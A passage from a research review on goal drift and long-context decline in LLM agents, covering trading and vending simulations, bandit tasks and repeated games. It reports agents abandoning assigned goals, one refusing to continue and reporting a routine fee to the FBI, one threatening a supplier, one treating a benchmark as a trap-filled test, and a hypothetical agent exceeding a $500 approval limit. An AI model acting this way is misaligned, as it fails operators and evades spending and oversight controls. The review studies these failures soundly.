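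*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) varies how much history agents can see and measures how often they do each other favours that bypass the intended workflow, over about a dozen episodes. Gemini's rate rose from 71% with no memory to 87.5% with the full history, while GPT's fell from 61% to 56% and DeepSeek's barely changed. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so only Gemini's change is large enough to take seriously. An agent with no memory can't know that a colleague helped it in an earlier episode, so with the full history Gemini may have done more favours because it was returning earlier ones.

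## Losing or copying a course of action in long solo tasks

An agent working alone can deviate from its original goal over time, which researchers call goal drift. The term doesn't specify a cause. One possible cause is forgetting, in which case the agent can't state its goal when asked. Another is pattern-matching, in which the agent repeats the kind of action that already fills its context, whether or not it still serves the goal. An agent that does this may still state its goal correctly.

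Copying earlier actions is often useful to an agent. One that has put 50 invoices in the right folder can file the next one the same way. Copying becomes a problem when the task calls for something different, and a long run makes this worse by supplying more examples to copy. Mistakes can spread in the same way, since each error left in the context makes another more likely. Each example also lengthens the context, so a late failure could come from either the examples or the length.

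### A trading agent with two goals

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a stock-trading simulation where the agent manages a fund. Each step is one quarter. The agent receives a budget, news and price forecasts, and uses tools to check companies' emissions and trade their stocks. Its instructions are either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. It can't do both, because the polluting stocks grow much faster than the clean ones.

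The drift score compares two runs. Let $\phi_b$ be the share of its budget that the agent invests in line with its goal in a baseline run, where nothing pushes against that goal, and let $\phi_e$ be the same share in the test run. The score is

$$GD = \max(\phi_b - \phi_e,\ 0).$$

If the agent invests 80% of its budget in line with the goal in the baseline run and 60% in the test run, the score is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$. A second score measures drift through inaction, where the agent fails to sell stocks that no longer fit the goal.

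In the first experiment, the agent received news articles and emails from investors that favoured the opposite goal but contained no instruction to adopt it. All four models drifted when the instructions simply stated the goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did worst when the goal was profit, with drift scores above 0.9. Telling the agents that the stated goal was their one and only goal reduced drift significantly in every model.

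The second experiment used this stronger wording and required the agent to change course. The agent's goal was to minimise emissions, but it first had to maximise profit until the fund reached $5 billion. After that, it was supposed to buy only clean stocks and sell the polluting ones. Nobody told the agent when the fund reached the target, so it had to check for itself. The researchers made the profit phase last up to 64 steps and then scored the agent on the next 10.

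Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept pursuing its original goal even after 64 steps, or more than 90,000 tokens. Its purchases never drifted from that goal in 240 runs, and it was only slightly slow to sell the old stocks under the hardest conditions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, even without pressure from emails or articles. That is around 23,000 tokens if its steps were about as long as Sonnet's. In all four models, a longer profit phase led to more drift, and drift through inaction was usually larger than drift through action. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, bought the right stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones.

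Arike and colleagues also asked the agents to state their goal at the end. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did in a large majority of runs. GPT-4o mini's behaviour is therefore not clear evidence that an agent can copy its past actions while it can still state its goal. It may have lost track of the goal, missed that the fund had reached $5 billion, or inferred its goal from its own purchases. The instructions stayed in the context throughout, so their deletion can't explain the wrong answers.

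### Filler and meaningless replies

To test whether length caused the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with an equally long message that repeated a single token. The agents then went through the 10 scored steps, in which emails and articles pushed them towards profit. Drift was much lower than with the real history, except for Claude 3.5 Haiku's failure to sell. Drift rose very little as the filler got longer.

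A second test kept the user's messages from the profit phase but replaced everything the agent had written, its tool calls and their results with a sentence made of random strings. The context then contained many examples of an agent answering sensible messages with nonsense. Drift rose with the number of examples, and the models that had drifted most in the original experiment tended to drift most here too.

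The first result is good evidence that distance from the instructions wasn't the main cause, at least up to the 32 steps tested. The researchers left out the 64-step version because of its cost. But a single repeated token is very easy to ignore. Length could still do harm when the extra text competes for the model's attention, as Yinuo Liu found in tests of recall.

The second result is harder to interpret because an agent that copies the nonsense can't call its tools, so it buys nothing and gets the maximum drift score. The test shows that these models copy their own past replies, even useless ones, but it doesn't show them adopting a different goal. Most of the correlations with the original drift scores were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive evidence. Elsewhere in the paper they call pattern-matching the primary mechanism of goal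 drift, which is a stronger claim than the tests support.

They also swapped histories between the best and worst models. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's profit phase than from its own. Claude bought the wrong stocks for the first time when it continued from GPT-4o mini's profit phase. Most of these differences were not significant, and Claude still did much better than GPT-4o mini with the same history. GPT-4o mini may have drifted less because it was copying Claude's written reasoning, which kept repeating the final goal.

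### Inheriting another agent's drift

A follow-up from March 2026 tested this kind of swap on newer models. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, used the same trading simulation but scored each step separately, so that an agent could recover. If $S$ is the amount invested in line with the goal, $M$ the amount invested against it and $T$ the total budget, the score is

$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\,\frac{S - M}{T}.$$

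An agent with 70% of its money in the right stocks and 30% in the wrong ones scores 0.3.

When emails and articles pushed against a profit goal for 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted again, but all the newer models showed little or no drift. Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, even though they had stayed on course for 30 steps in their own runs. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

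This comparison nearly holds length fixed, much like the sanitisation test in *The Memory Curse*. Qwen3-235B handled a history of 30 steps well when the decisions in it were its own and badly when they were GPT-4o mini's, so length alone can't explain the difference. Copying could explain it, but so could other parts of the setup. The new agent also inherited a portfolio full of the wrong stocks, which it had to sell. And once an agent has drifted, the simulation sends out articles praising its new direction, which a model might have taken as a reason to continue.

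In another version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 16 or 32 steps, and the new model took over the run 10 steps after that goal had expired. GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently returned to zero drift after the 32-step version. Most of the others named the right goal and invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks. They drifted less after 16 steps, but the longer version contains both more text and more examples of pursuing the temporary goal, so this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

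Part of this drift probably came from a misunderstanding. GPT-5-mini left some of the wrong stocks in place when the prompt didn't say that the budget included stocks the agent already held, but it recovered fully with a clearer prompt. Most other models improved only slightly or not at all with the clearer prompt, so ambiguity doesn't explain all of the drift.

Menon and colleagues also found drift in agents that continued from their own history. After an agent had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its instructions to call for lower emissions, without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched to lowering emissions, and the GPT and Gemini models reliably did. Fifteen steps is a short history for these models, so long-context decline is an unlikely cause.

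The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where the agent had to put insured patients first in the queue while messages and deaths pushed it to treat the sickest first. Of the models that took over from a drifting GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B failed to recover well. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue is less confusing than managing a portfolio. An inherited history therefore seems most dangerous when the agent must undo earlier actions as well as stop repeating them.

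### Pokémon beyond 100,000 tokens

Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes similar repetition in a much longer run. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, had Gemini 2.5 Pro play Pokémon Blue, a game that takes a person dozens of hours. The model accepts about a million tokens, but when the context grew well beyond 100,000, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. Google's researchers suggest that retrieving facts from a long context and planning from one are different abilities.

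They also call the observation anecdotal. Nobody gave the agent the same game position with a shorter history, or with a long history that contained fewer actions to copy. The 100,000-token figure is a useful warning to developers, but it isn't a measured threshold. The repetition could come from the number of past actions as easily as from the length of the history.

The same report describes context poisoning, in which false information about the game gets into the agent's goals or summary. The agent may then spend a long time pursuing something impossible. It is faithfully following its notes, as a model with perfect recall would, even though its behaviour looks like goal drift from outside.

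### Did Vending-Bench agents fail when their memory filled up?

Backlund and Petersson tested whether a full context explains late failures in the vending-machine simulation. They recorded the day the history reached its 30,000-token limit and the day the agent stopped selling anything, and averaged each over five runs.

| Model | Memory full (day) | Sales stop (day) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
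| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The date a model's memory filled was only weakly correlated (0.167) with the date it stopped selling, so Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't be the only cause of the failures. They also note that agents failed even with memory limited to 10,000 tokens.

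The conclusion is reasonable, but the correlation is weak support for it because it depends heavily on one model. Among the eight models other than Gemini 2.0 Pro, the correlation is 0.81. That isn't good evidence for an effect of length either, because some models do much more in a simulated day than others, which would bring both dates forward even if neither caused the other.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Pro failed long before their memory was full, so something else must have caused their failures. Five other models stopped selling 2 to 15 days after their memory filled. At that point the context reached its greatest length and the program began to drop old messages, so either could explain the timing.

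Judging by the transcripts, many failures began as o3-mini's did, when the agent wrongly believed an order had arrived. The supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning, before the goods came. In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent declared the business closed, reported to the FBI that the continuing $2 daily fee was theft, and refused to go on. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

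In both runs, the agent's own alarmed messages accumulated in its context and may have made further ones more likely. Each threat went further than the last, so the agent wasn't simply repeating itself. An agent can recover from this kind of failure. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared at message 245 that its business had failed, then did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. At message 1,081 it worked out from the date on an old email that the goods had arrived after it tried to stock them, and it went back to selling.

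### A full simulated year

The newest models no longer show this kind of collapse. *Vending-Bench 2*, from Backlund and Petersson's company Andon Labs, is a harder version of the test that covers a simulated year, or 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Suppliers may cheat the agent or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. According to Andon Labs, the best models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, with no sign of deteriorating. In the original test, every model, on average, stopped selling before the end of the run.

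GPT-6 Astra leads the published ranking with an average of $15,515, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. In Andon Labs' September 2026 post *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Claude Opus 5.5 $9,235. The steadier behaviour is probably not due only to better models, because the new version of the benchmark also gives agents better tools for taking notes and setting reminders.

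A low score in this test doesn't necessarily mean that the agent deteriorated. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet. Its strategy was poor but doesn't point to a failing memory. The model recognised the test and recalled details from the original paper. It suspected traps all year, taking a supplier's bankruptcy for a set-up and customers' complaints for exam questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts.

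Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, roughly four times what the leading model, GPT-6 Astra, earned. The best agents stay active to the end, so most of that gap probably comes from how well they buy and negotiate throughout the year.

### Does drift level off?

It would be natural to expect drift to keep growing as a conversation gets longer. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level instead. At each turn $t$, they compare the probabilities that the tested model assigns to possible outputs, $q_t$, with those of a reference model, $p_t$. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

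$$D_t = \sum_y q_t(y)\,\log\frac{q_t(y)}{p_t(y)},$$

which is zero when the two models agree completely. The reference is GPT-4.1, which receives the original goal and the same conversation.

They then model how the divergence changes from one turn to the next:

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t.$$

Here $g$ is a systematic push up or down, $\eta_t$ is random noise of limited size, and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. If $g$ pushes high values down and low values up, the divergence settles around a level $D^*$. That level was estimated by fitting a straight line, $D_{t+1} - D_t = a + bD_t$. The expected change is zero at $D^* = -a/b$.

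Dongre and colleagues had models rewrite a passage eight times under fixed rules, such as a formal tone, while the user asked for an increasingly casual style. In some runs, the researchers repeated the rules at turns 3 and 6.

| Model | Reminders | $a$ | $b$ | Estimated level $D^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 29.2 | −1.43 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | 42.9 | −2.44 | 17.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | No | 15.5 | −1.05 | 14.8 |
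| Llama-3.1-70B | Yes | 15.8 | −1.01 | 15.7 |

Pure noise would produce a fitted $b$ of about −1, because if the divergence at each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, a high value would usually be followed by a lower one. Dongre and colleagues take the negative values of $b$ as evidence of a force that restores the model to its usual level, but noise could also explain a value near −1. The results for the 70B model therefore show no sign of drift building up, and they don't show the model recovering from drift.

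The fit for the smaller model with reminders contradicts the theory. With $b = -2.44$, each deviation from $D^*$ is multiplied by $1 + b = -1.44$ at the next turn, so it changes sign and grows by 44%, and the process never settles. The most likely explanation is that eight turns are too few for a reliable estimate.

Eight turns are also too few to rule out slow growth. The 70B model's divergence typically varied by about 4 points around the fitted line, so a steady rise of 0.2 points per turn, which adds up to 1.4 points over the experiment, would be too small to detect. Over 500 turns, the same rise would add 100 points. The second experiment, in which models played customers of a shop or an airline, lasted only about 10 turns.

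The measure would also miss any pattern-matching that GPT-4.1 and the tested model share. Both read the same conversation, so if the history misleads them in the same way, the divergence between them does not rise.

There is better evidence that reminders help. In the customer simulations, restating the goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6 to 12% and raised another model's ratings of how well the replies fitted the goal by 16 to 27%. In the rewriting task, however, the estimated level of divergence for Llama-3.1-70B rose slightly with reminders. The models were also older ones with downloadable weights, and the conversations were far shorter than an agent's run.

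Drift can also stabilise at a bad level. The o3-mini agent that announced the next day for about 1,300 messages had settled into a steady pattern. Dongre and colleagues may be right that most drift stops growing, but an agent that changes course at step 100 and stays on the new course still behaves differently late in the run.

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that drift speeds up over hundreds of interactions and cuts the success rate from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, with agents modelled on the supposed characteristics of GPT-4 and two Claude models, and Rath describes the results as projections. The limitations section is misleading on this point because it refers to data from financial services and to observation periods of up to 18 months. Acceleration in a simulation like this reflects its assumptions, so the paper offers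 a hypothesis about long runs but no evidence for it.

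## Why decline is easily mistaken for learning

By round 300 of a game, an agent has seen far more of its partner than it had at round 3, and its context has usually become much longer. Either change could alter its behaviour, but observers tend to assume that it learned something. To find out which change was responsible, an experimenter has to ask what the agent would have done in situations that never came up in the run.

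A change in an agent's behaviour is due to learning if the agent would have changed the same way after receiving the same information in a short text. It is due to decline if the agent would have changed as its context grew, even if the information in it had stayed the same.

| | Short context | Long context |
|---|---|---|
| Early information | An early round | The early history plus filler |
| Late information | A brief statement of the later facts | A late round |

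An ordinary run provides only the early round and the late round, and the experimenter has to create the other two situations. Let $B(I, L)$ be the agent's cooperation rate when its context holds information $I$ and is $L$ tokens long, with subscript 0 for early and 1 for late. The total change then splits into two parts:

$$B(I_1,L_1)-B(I_0,L_0)=\underbrace{B(I_1,L_0)-B(I_0,L_0)}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{B(I_1,L_1)-B(I_1,L_0)}_{\text{decline}}.$$

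Suppose an agent cooperates 90% of the time early in a run and 40% of the time late in it, and a brief statement of its partner's record brings cooperation to 60%. Learning then accounts for the 30-point drop from 90% to 60%, and decline for the 20-point drop from 60% to 40%. Adding filler to the early history might lower cooperation by only 5 points, because a long context probably does less harm when there is little to remember. The size of the decline can therefore depend on which information the experimenter holds fixed.

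Learning and decline can also cancel out. An agent that faces a constant defector should learn to defect, but decline may later push it back towards cooperation, as may have happened to Llama 2 in Fontana and colleagues' games. The agent's cooperation rate could then be the same at the end as at the start, even though both effects had changed it along the way.

### The usual argument for learning

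Most claims that an agent learned during a run rest on an argument like this:

1. Information accumulates from round to round.
2. The agent can use it.
3. Nothing else that affects the agent's choices changes with the round number.
4. So if the agent behaves differently late in the run, it has learned.

*Can LLMs effectively provide game-theoretic-based scenarios for cybersecurity?* (2025) reports that penalties fell over the rounds of a repeated prisoner's dilemma for Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large. It interprets this as a sign of growing cooperation, consistent with agents that reciprocate to earn more in the long run. That may be right, but a model that cooperates by default and uses the log of past rounds less and less would produce the same trend.

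Premise 3 is false whenever the program keeps the full history, because every round adds tokens. Suppose the cooperation rate $c_t$ in round $t$ depends on the agent's information, which grows by one unit a round, and on the length of its context, which grows by $m$ tokens a round:

$$c_t = a + bt + d\,(L_0 + mt) = (a + dL_0) + (b + dm)\,t.$$

A plot of cooperation against round number shows only the combined effect of new information and growing context length. If cooperation falls by 0.2 points a round, information may account for the whole decline, or it may be raising cooperation by 0.1 points a round while length lowers it by 0.3. Repeating the same game a thousand times wouldn't separate the two effects, but changing the amount of text each round adds would. For example, the experimenter could record the same moves in a wordier format and check whether the slope changes.

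Many models recall less and reason worse as the context grows, so premise 2 gets weaker over the same rounds. The argument is therefore least reliable late in a run, when people use it.

Even premise 1 provides less support than it seems to, because new rounds soon add little information. If a partner cooperates at random half the time, an agent that estimates this rate from $n$ rounds has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.25/n}$, which is about 16 percentage points after 10 rounds, 5 after 100 and 2 after 500. The last 400 rounds reduce the error by only about 3 points but add four times as many tokens as the first 100. Unless the partner changes its behaviour, a large shift in the agent's behaviour after round 100 is hard to explain as a response to new evidence about the partner.

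### Varying information and length

*Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents' notes, comes closest to completing the table. The models solved ARC-AGI puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids. The researchers filled the context with other puzzles, either with or without solutions. Those without solutions added length but little useful information. Each score is an average over ten runs.

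| Other puzzles in the context | Model | Shorter context | Longer context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolved (99,000 or 791,000 tokens) | GPT-5.5 | 44.2 | 42.0 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 28.2 | 24.6 |
| Solved (251,000 or 733,000 tokens) | GPT-5.5 | 61.0 | 59.2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 43.4 | 41.2 |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 87.6 | 86.0 |

*Percentage of puzzles solved.*

In the longer contexts, solutions raised both GPT models' scores by about 17 points, so the models were still learning from examples at more than 700,000 tokens. The extra length lowered their scores by only 2 to 4 points. None of the drops was statistically significant, though GPT-5.4's results with unsolved puzzles are compatible with a drop of up to about 8 points.

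The experiment didn't include a short context, so it can't detect a decline within the first 99,000 tokens. In another experiment in the paper, GPT-5.4 scored 38.6% with no memory, 10 points higher than with 99,000 tokens of unsolved puzzles, although the two set-ups may not be comparable. The longer version with solutions also contains three times as many solved puzzles, and their benefit could hide some of the harm from length. Still, if one of these models starts with a long context, length alone is unlikely to explain a large change late in the run.

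### Forgiveness or a lost record?

Suppose a partner defected in round 12 and has cooperated ever since. The agent punished it for a while but is cooperating again by round 200. If the agent has forgiven its partner, it should also cooperate after reading one line saying that the partner defected once, long ago. If it defects after reading that line but cooperates when it has the full log, it hasn't forgiven the partner and has probably lost track of the defection. Neither explanation applies if the program shows the agent only the last 80 rounds, because the defection is no longer in the context.

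Defection late in a run is harder to classify. Suppose an agent wrongly remembers a defection in round 37, and its response sets off lasting mutual defection. By round 60 the log is full of real defections. A short, accurate summary of it would lead almost any agent to defect, so a test at that point would classify the agent's behaviour as learning, even though the conflict began with a false memory. The experimenter has to go back to the first round in which the agent changed its behaviour.

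### Repetition or convergence?

An agent that keeps making the same choice may have settled into an equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing only its own choice, or it may just be repeating itself. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma 2 models a choice of ten buttons with different average rewards, along with a history in which one button appeared up to 100 times in a row. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, even when its average reward was low. The 27-billion-parameter model did so 14% of the time.

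The larger model instead favoured the best button it had already tried. In games of 50 steps it tried 6.5 of the 10 buttons on average, and it rarely tried a new one after the first 10 steps. Favouring a known button in this way is learning by the definition above, since the model would presumably make the same choice if given a short list of the rewards so far. But it is poor learning, because the agent may never find the best button.

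An agent can also repeat a choice because of something it believed before the run began. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) tested models on repeated choices among three options with misleading labels. In a clothing-recommendation task, OLMo-3.1-32B always chose the worst option when it was labelled "Highest". The model saw only each option's average reward so far, so the context barely grew and long-context decline can't explain the choices.

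*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) makes a related objection to experiments in which agents play a game and come to agree on a shared name for something. Models can recognise the structure of such a game and predict that the players will converge, so their agreement may reflect training data rather than a convention they developed themselves. The paper suggests testing them on a completely new game. But even an agent that expects convergence has to get the chosen name from the run, so at least this part of its behaviour is learned.

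### Imitation and missing rules

The term "in-context learning" adds to the confusion. Researchers use it for a model picking up a task from examples in its context, with no change to its weights. An agent that defects because its log contains 80 of its own defections is arguably doing this, but it hasn't necessarily learned anything about its partner or whether defecting benefits it.

Neither counterfactual definition fits this case well. The sentence "you have defected 80 times" states the same fact as the 80 lines but may affect the agent much less. If so, the change in behaviour isn't learning in the sense used here, and if 80 lines of neutral filler have no effect, length alone doesn't cause it either. Imitation is better treated as a separate effect of accumulated content. It may partly explain why Liu and colleagues found less cooperation with longer histories. They suggest that records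 of defection crowd the context and outweigh a model's inclination to cooperate.

A summary can preserve what an agent learned but omit a rule that limited how the agent could use it. Suppose a purchasing agent has to ask before it spends more than $500, and it learns that bulk orders are cheaper. The program running the agent then compacts the history to a note to order in bulk, and the agent places a $2,000 order without asking. The agent overspent because the note left out the spending rule, but an observer could easily conclude that it had also learned to ignore the limit. Adding the rule back to the note should stop the overspending without affecting the preference for bulk orders.

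### Raw and summarised histories

If a long history and a short summary contain the same information, comparing them is a direct test for decline. The simplest setting for this is a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. Suppose button $a$ wins with probability $p_a$, and the agent has pressed it $N_a$ times and won $S_a$ times. The probability of the wins and losses it has seen is

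$$\prod_a p_a^{S_a}(1-p_a)^{N_a-S_a}.$$

The order of the presses doesn't appear in this formula, so the agent can learn as much about the buttons from two numbers per button as from the full list. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (2026) proves a similar result for rewards that follow a bell curve. If a model meets the paper's assumptions, the history affects its choices only through the number of presses and the total reward for each button.

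Totals don't summarize most games this well. A partner who cooperated for 40 rounds and then defected for 40 has the same totals as one who alternated for 80, but the two call for very different responses.

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, an early comparison, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 choose among five buttons. One button won 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. The model saw either a raw list of its past rounds or the number of presses and average reward for each button. They counted a run as a failure if the model never pressed the best button in the second half of the run.

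When GPT-4 was given a hint to explore and a reminder to reason step by step, it failed in 12% of 200-round runs with the raw list and 3% with the summary. With 40 runs of each kind, that is about five failures against one, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in five. The typical reward was higher with the raw list. Without the hint and the step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 failed in 5 of 10 shorter runs with the raw list and 6 of 10 with the summary, so the summary alone wasn't enough to prevent failure.

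Long-context decline probably had little to do with the failures with the raw list. Two hundred short lines are perhaps 2,000 tokens, and besides shortening the history, the summary did the arithmetic for the model. In many of the failed runs across the study, GPT-4 abandoned the best button after only a few rounds, when the list was even shorter. To an observer, such an agent would seem to have found its favourite button and stuck with it.

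#### Route choices

In a later experiment with longer histories, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (*The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, 2025) had 18 copies of GPT-4o choose routes through a road network for 40 rounds. In one version of the game, a bridge connects two routes that get slower as more drivers use them. At equilibrium every driver takes the bridge, although all of them would be better off if it didn't exist. The agents received either a full transcript or a summary listing the results of every round. They saw either their payoffs or their regret, meaning how much more they would have earned on the best route.

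| What the agents saw | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Payoffs, and everyone's routes | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Payoffs, and only their own routes | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Regret, and everyone's routes | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Regret, and only their own routes | 17.5 | 17.7 |

*Average number of agents, out of 18, that took the bridge. Human players averaged 14.8.*

Goodyear and colleagues also measured whether play moved closer to equilibrium over the rounds. In the version of the game without a bridge, play moved steadily closer when agents received summaries, but showed little or no trend when they received full transcripts. Decline may therefore have hidden or prevented learning here, rather than being mistaken for it.

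But the full transcripts also contained the agents' earlier reasoning, which the summaries left out. The agents could have been repeating old mistakes or reacting too strongly to the latest round, as Goodyear and colleagues suspected from reading some of the transcripts. When agents saw only their own routes and their regret, they did almost as well with full transcripts as with summaries, so growing length alone didn't stop them from finding the equilibrium.

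#### When shorter is worse

Mittal (2026) found the opposite in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, using tasks such as tracking several account balances. As the number of steps grew, success fell faster for agents with a shortened history than for agents with the full one. Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not context length, causes the failures.

The comparison doesn't establish this, because the shortened history also left out some of the agent's earlier work, and losing that information could have done more harm than the shorter context did good. Average accuracy per step also fell, from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. Mittal takes this to mean that agents become more likely to make errors as a run goes on. But a wrong balance makes later balances wrong too, so accuracy would fall even if the chance of a new error stayed constant.

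A summary's quality also depends on who writes it. Krishnamurthy's program calculated exact averages, whereas the agents in Zhang and Lin's study wrote lessons in prose and kept revising them. GPT-5.4's accuracy on 33 puzzles fell from 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision, even though it had correct solutions to work from. The revised notes merged different kinds of puzzle and dropped exceptions and conditions. Raw examples worked much better, raising GPT-5.4's accuracy in the main test from 38.6% to 76.6%, with no decline over the run.

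Stronger models had the same trouble when they managed their own notes. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without notes and reached 80% with them, but fell to 68% by step 400. Its notes had become less accurate, so even a model with perfect recall could have got worse. An observer might instead think that the agent had learned and then suffered from a long context.

### Blaming decline for good reasoning

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and treat a sensible late change as a failure of memory. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) shows that agents eventually reach an equilibrium in an infinitely repeated game if they update their beliefs from the history and get better at choosing the best response. This can happen late in a run, so an agent that changes its strategy at round 200 may have only just worked out what its partner is doing.

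The paper also finds that an agent that looks only one move ahead can't sustain equilibria that depend on future rewards. In the prisoner's dilemma, such an agent will tend to defect even if it remembers the game perfectly.

An agent also has good reason to change its behaviour if it knows which round is the last. With the usual payoffs, an agent that defects against a grim-trigger partner gains 2 points now and loses 2 points in every later round. If there is always a 99% chance of another round, as in Liu and colleagues' games, the agent can expect 99 more rounds and so an average later loss of 198 points. This expected loss is the same in every round, so an approaching end can't explain a late drop in cooperation in those games. It could explain one in games with an announced length, where the later loss shrinks to zero by the last round.

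An experimenter can check whether agents defect because the game is about to end by announcing a different length. If they defect near round 60 of a 60-round game and near round 100 of a 100-round game, they are responding to the end. If they start at round 50 in both, the cause is more likely to be the content or length of the history.

### Four checks

The most obvious check is to ask a copy of the agent what its partner did in a particular round. A wrong answer shows that the agent's memory is unreliable, which may explain an unprovoked defection. A correct answer shows only that the agent can find the fact when asked, and it may still not use that fact when choosing a move. In Schmied and colleagues' experiments, 87% of the models' written reasoning was correct, but even when it was, the models chose the option with the highest reward so far 64% of the time instead of acting on that reasoning.

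Adding filler to the history from early in a run shows whether length can change the agent's behaviour when the agent has learned nothing new. If the behaviour changes, that is strong evidence of decline. If it doesn't, the filler may have been too easy to ignore, like the repeated token in Arike and colleagues' trading simulation.

The experimenter can also briefly restate the important facts at the end of the long context. If the agent then goes back to its earlier behaviour, it had probably lost track of those facts. But repeating them also shows the agent that they matter and saves it from having to select them itself. A restatement can also do some of the agent's reasoning for it. For example, the summaries in *EVOLvE* (2024), another study of bandit problems, can include a calculated bonus for trying each option.

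The test closest to the definition of learning is to restart the agent in a new, short context that contains the same facts but none of the old transcript. If the agent behaves as it did late in the run, it was probably responding to the information. If it behaves differently, something in the transcript affected its behaviour, but this test can't show whether the cause was the transcript's length, the agent's earlier reasoning or the record of its past moves.

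All four checks are more informative when the copy plays on for many rounds. As a shortcut, Krishnamurthy and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 ready-made histories of 30 rounds and looked only at its next choice. Two of the four prompt designs they tested this way seemed normal, although both had failed over whole runs. The results also depended heavily on what had produced the history. Even a standard exploration algorithm chose the least-tried button 46% of the time after random histories, but only 9% after histories it had produced itself.
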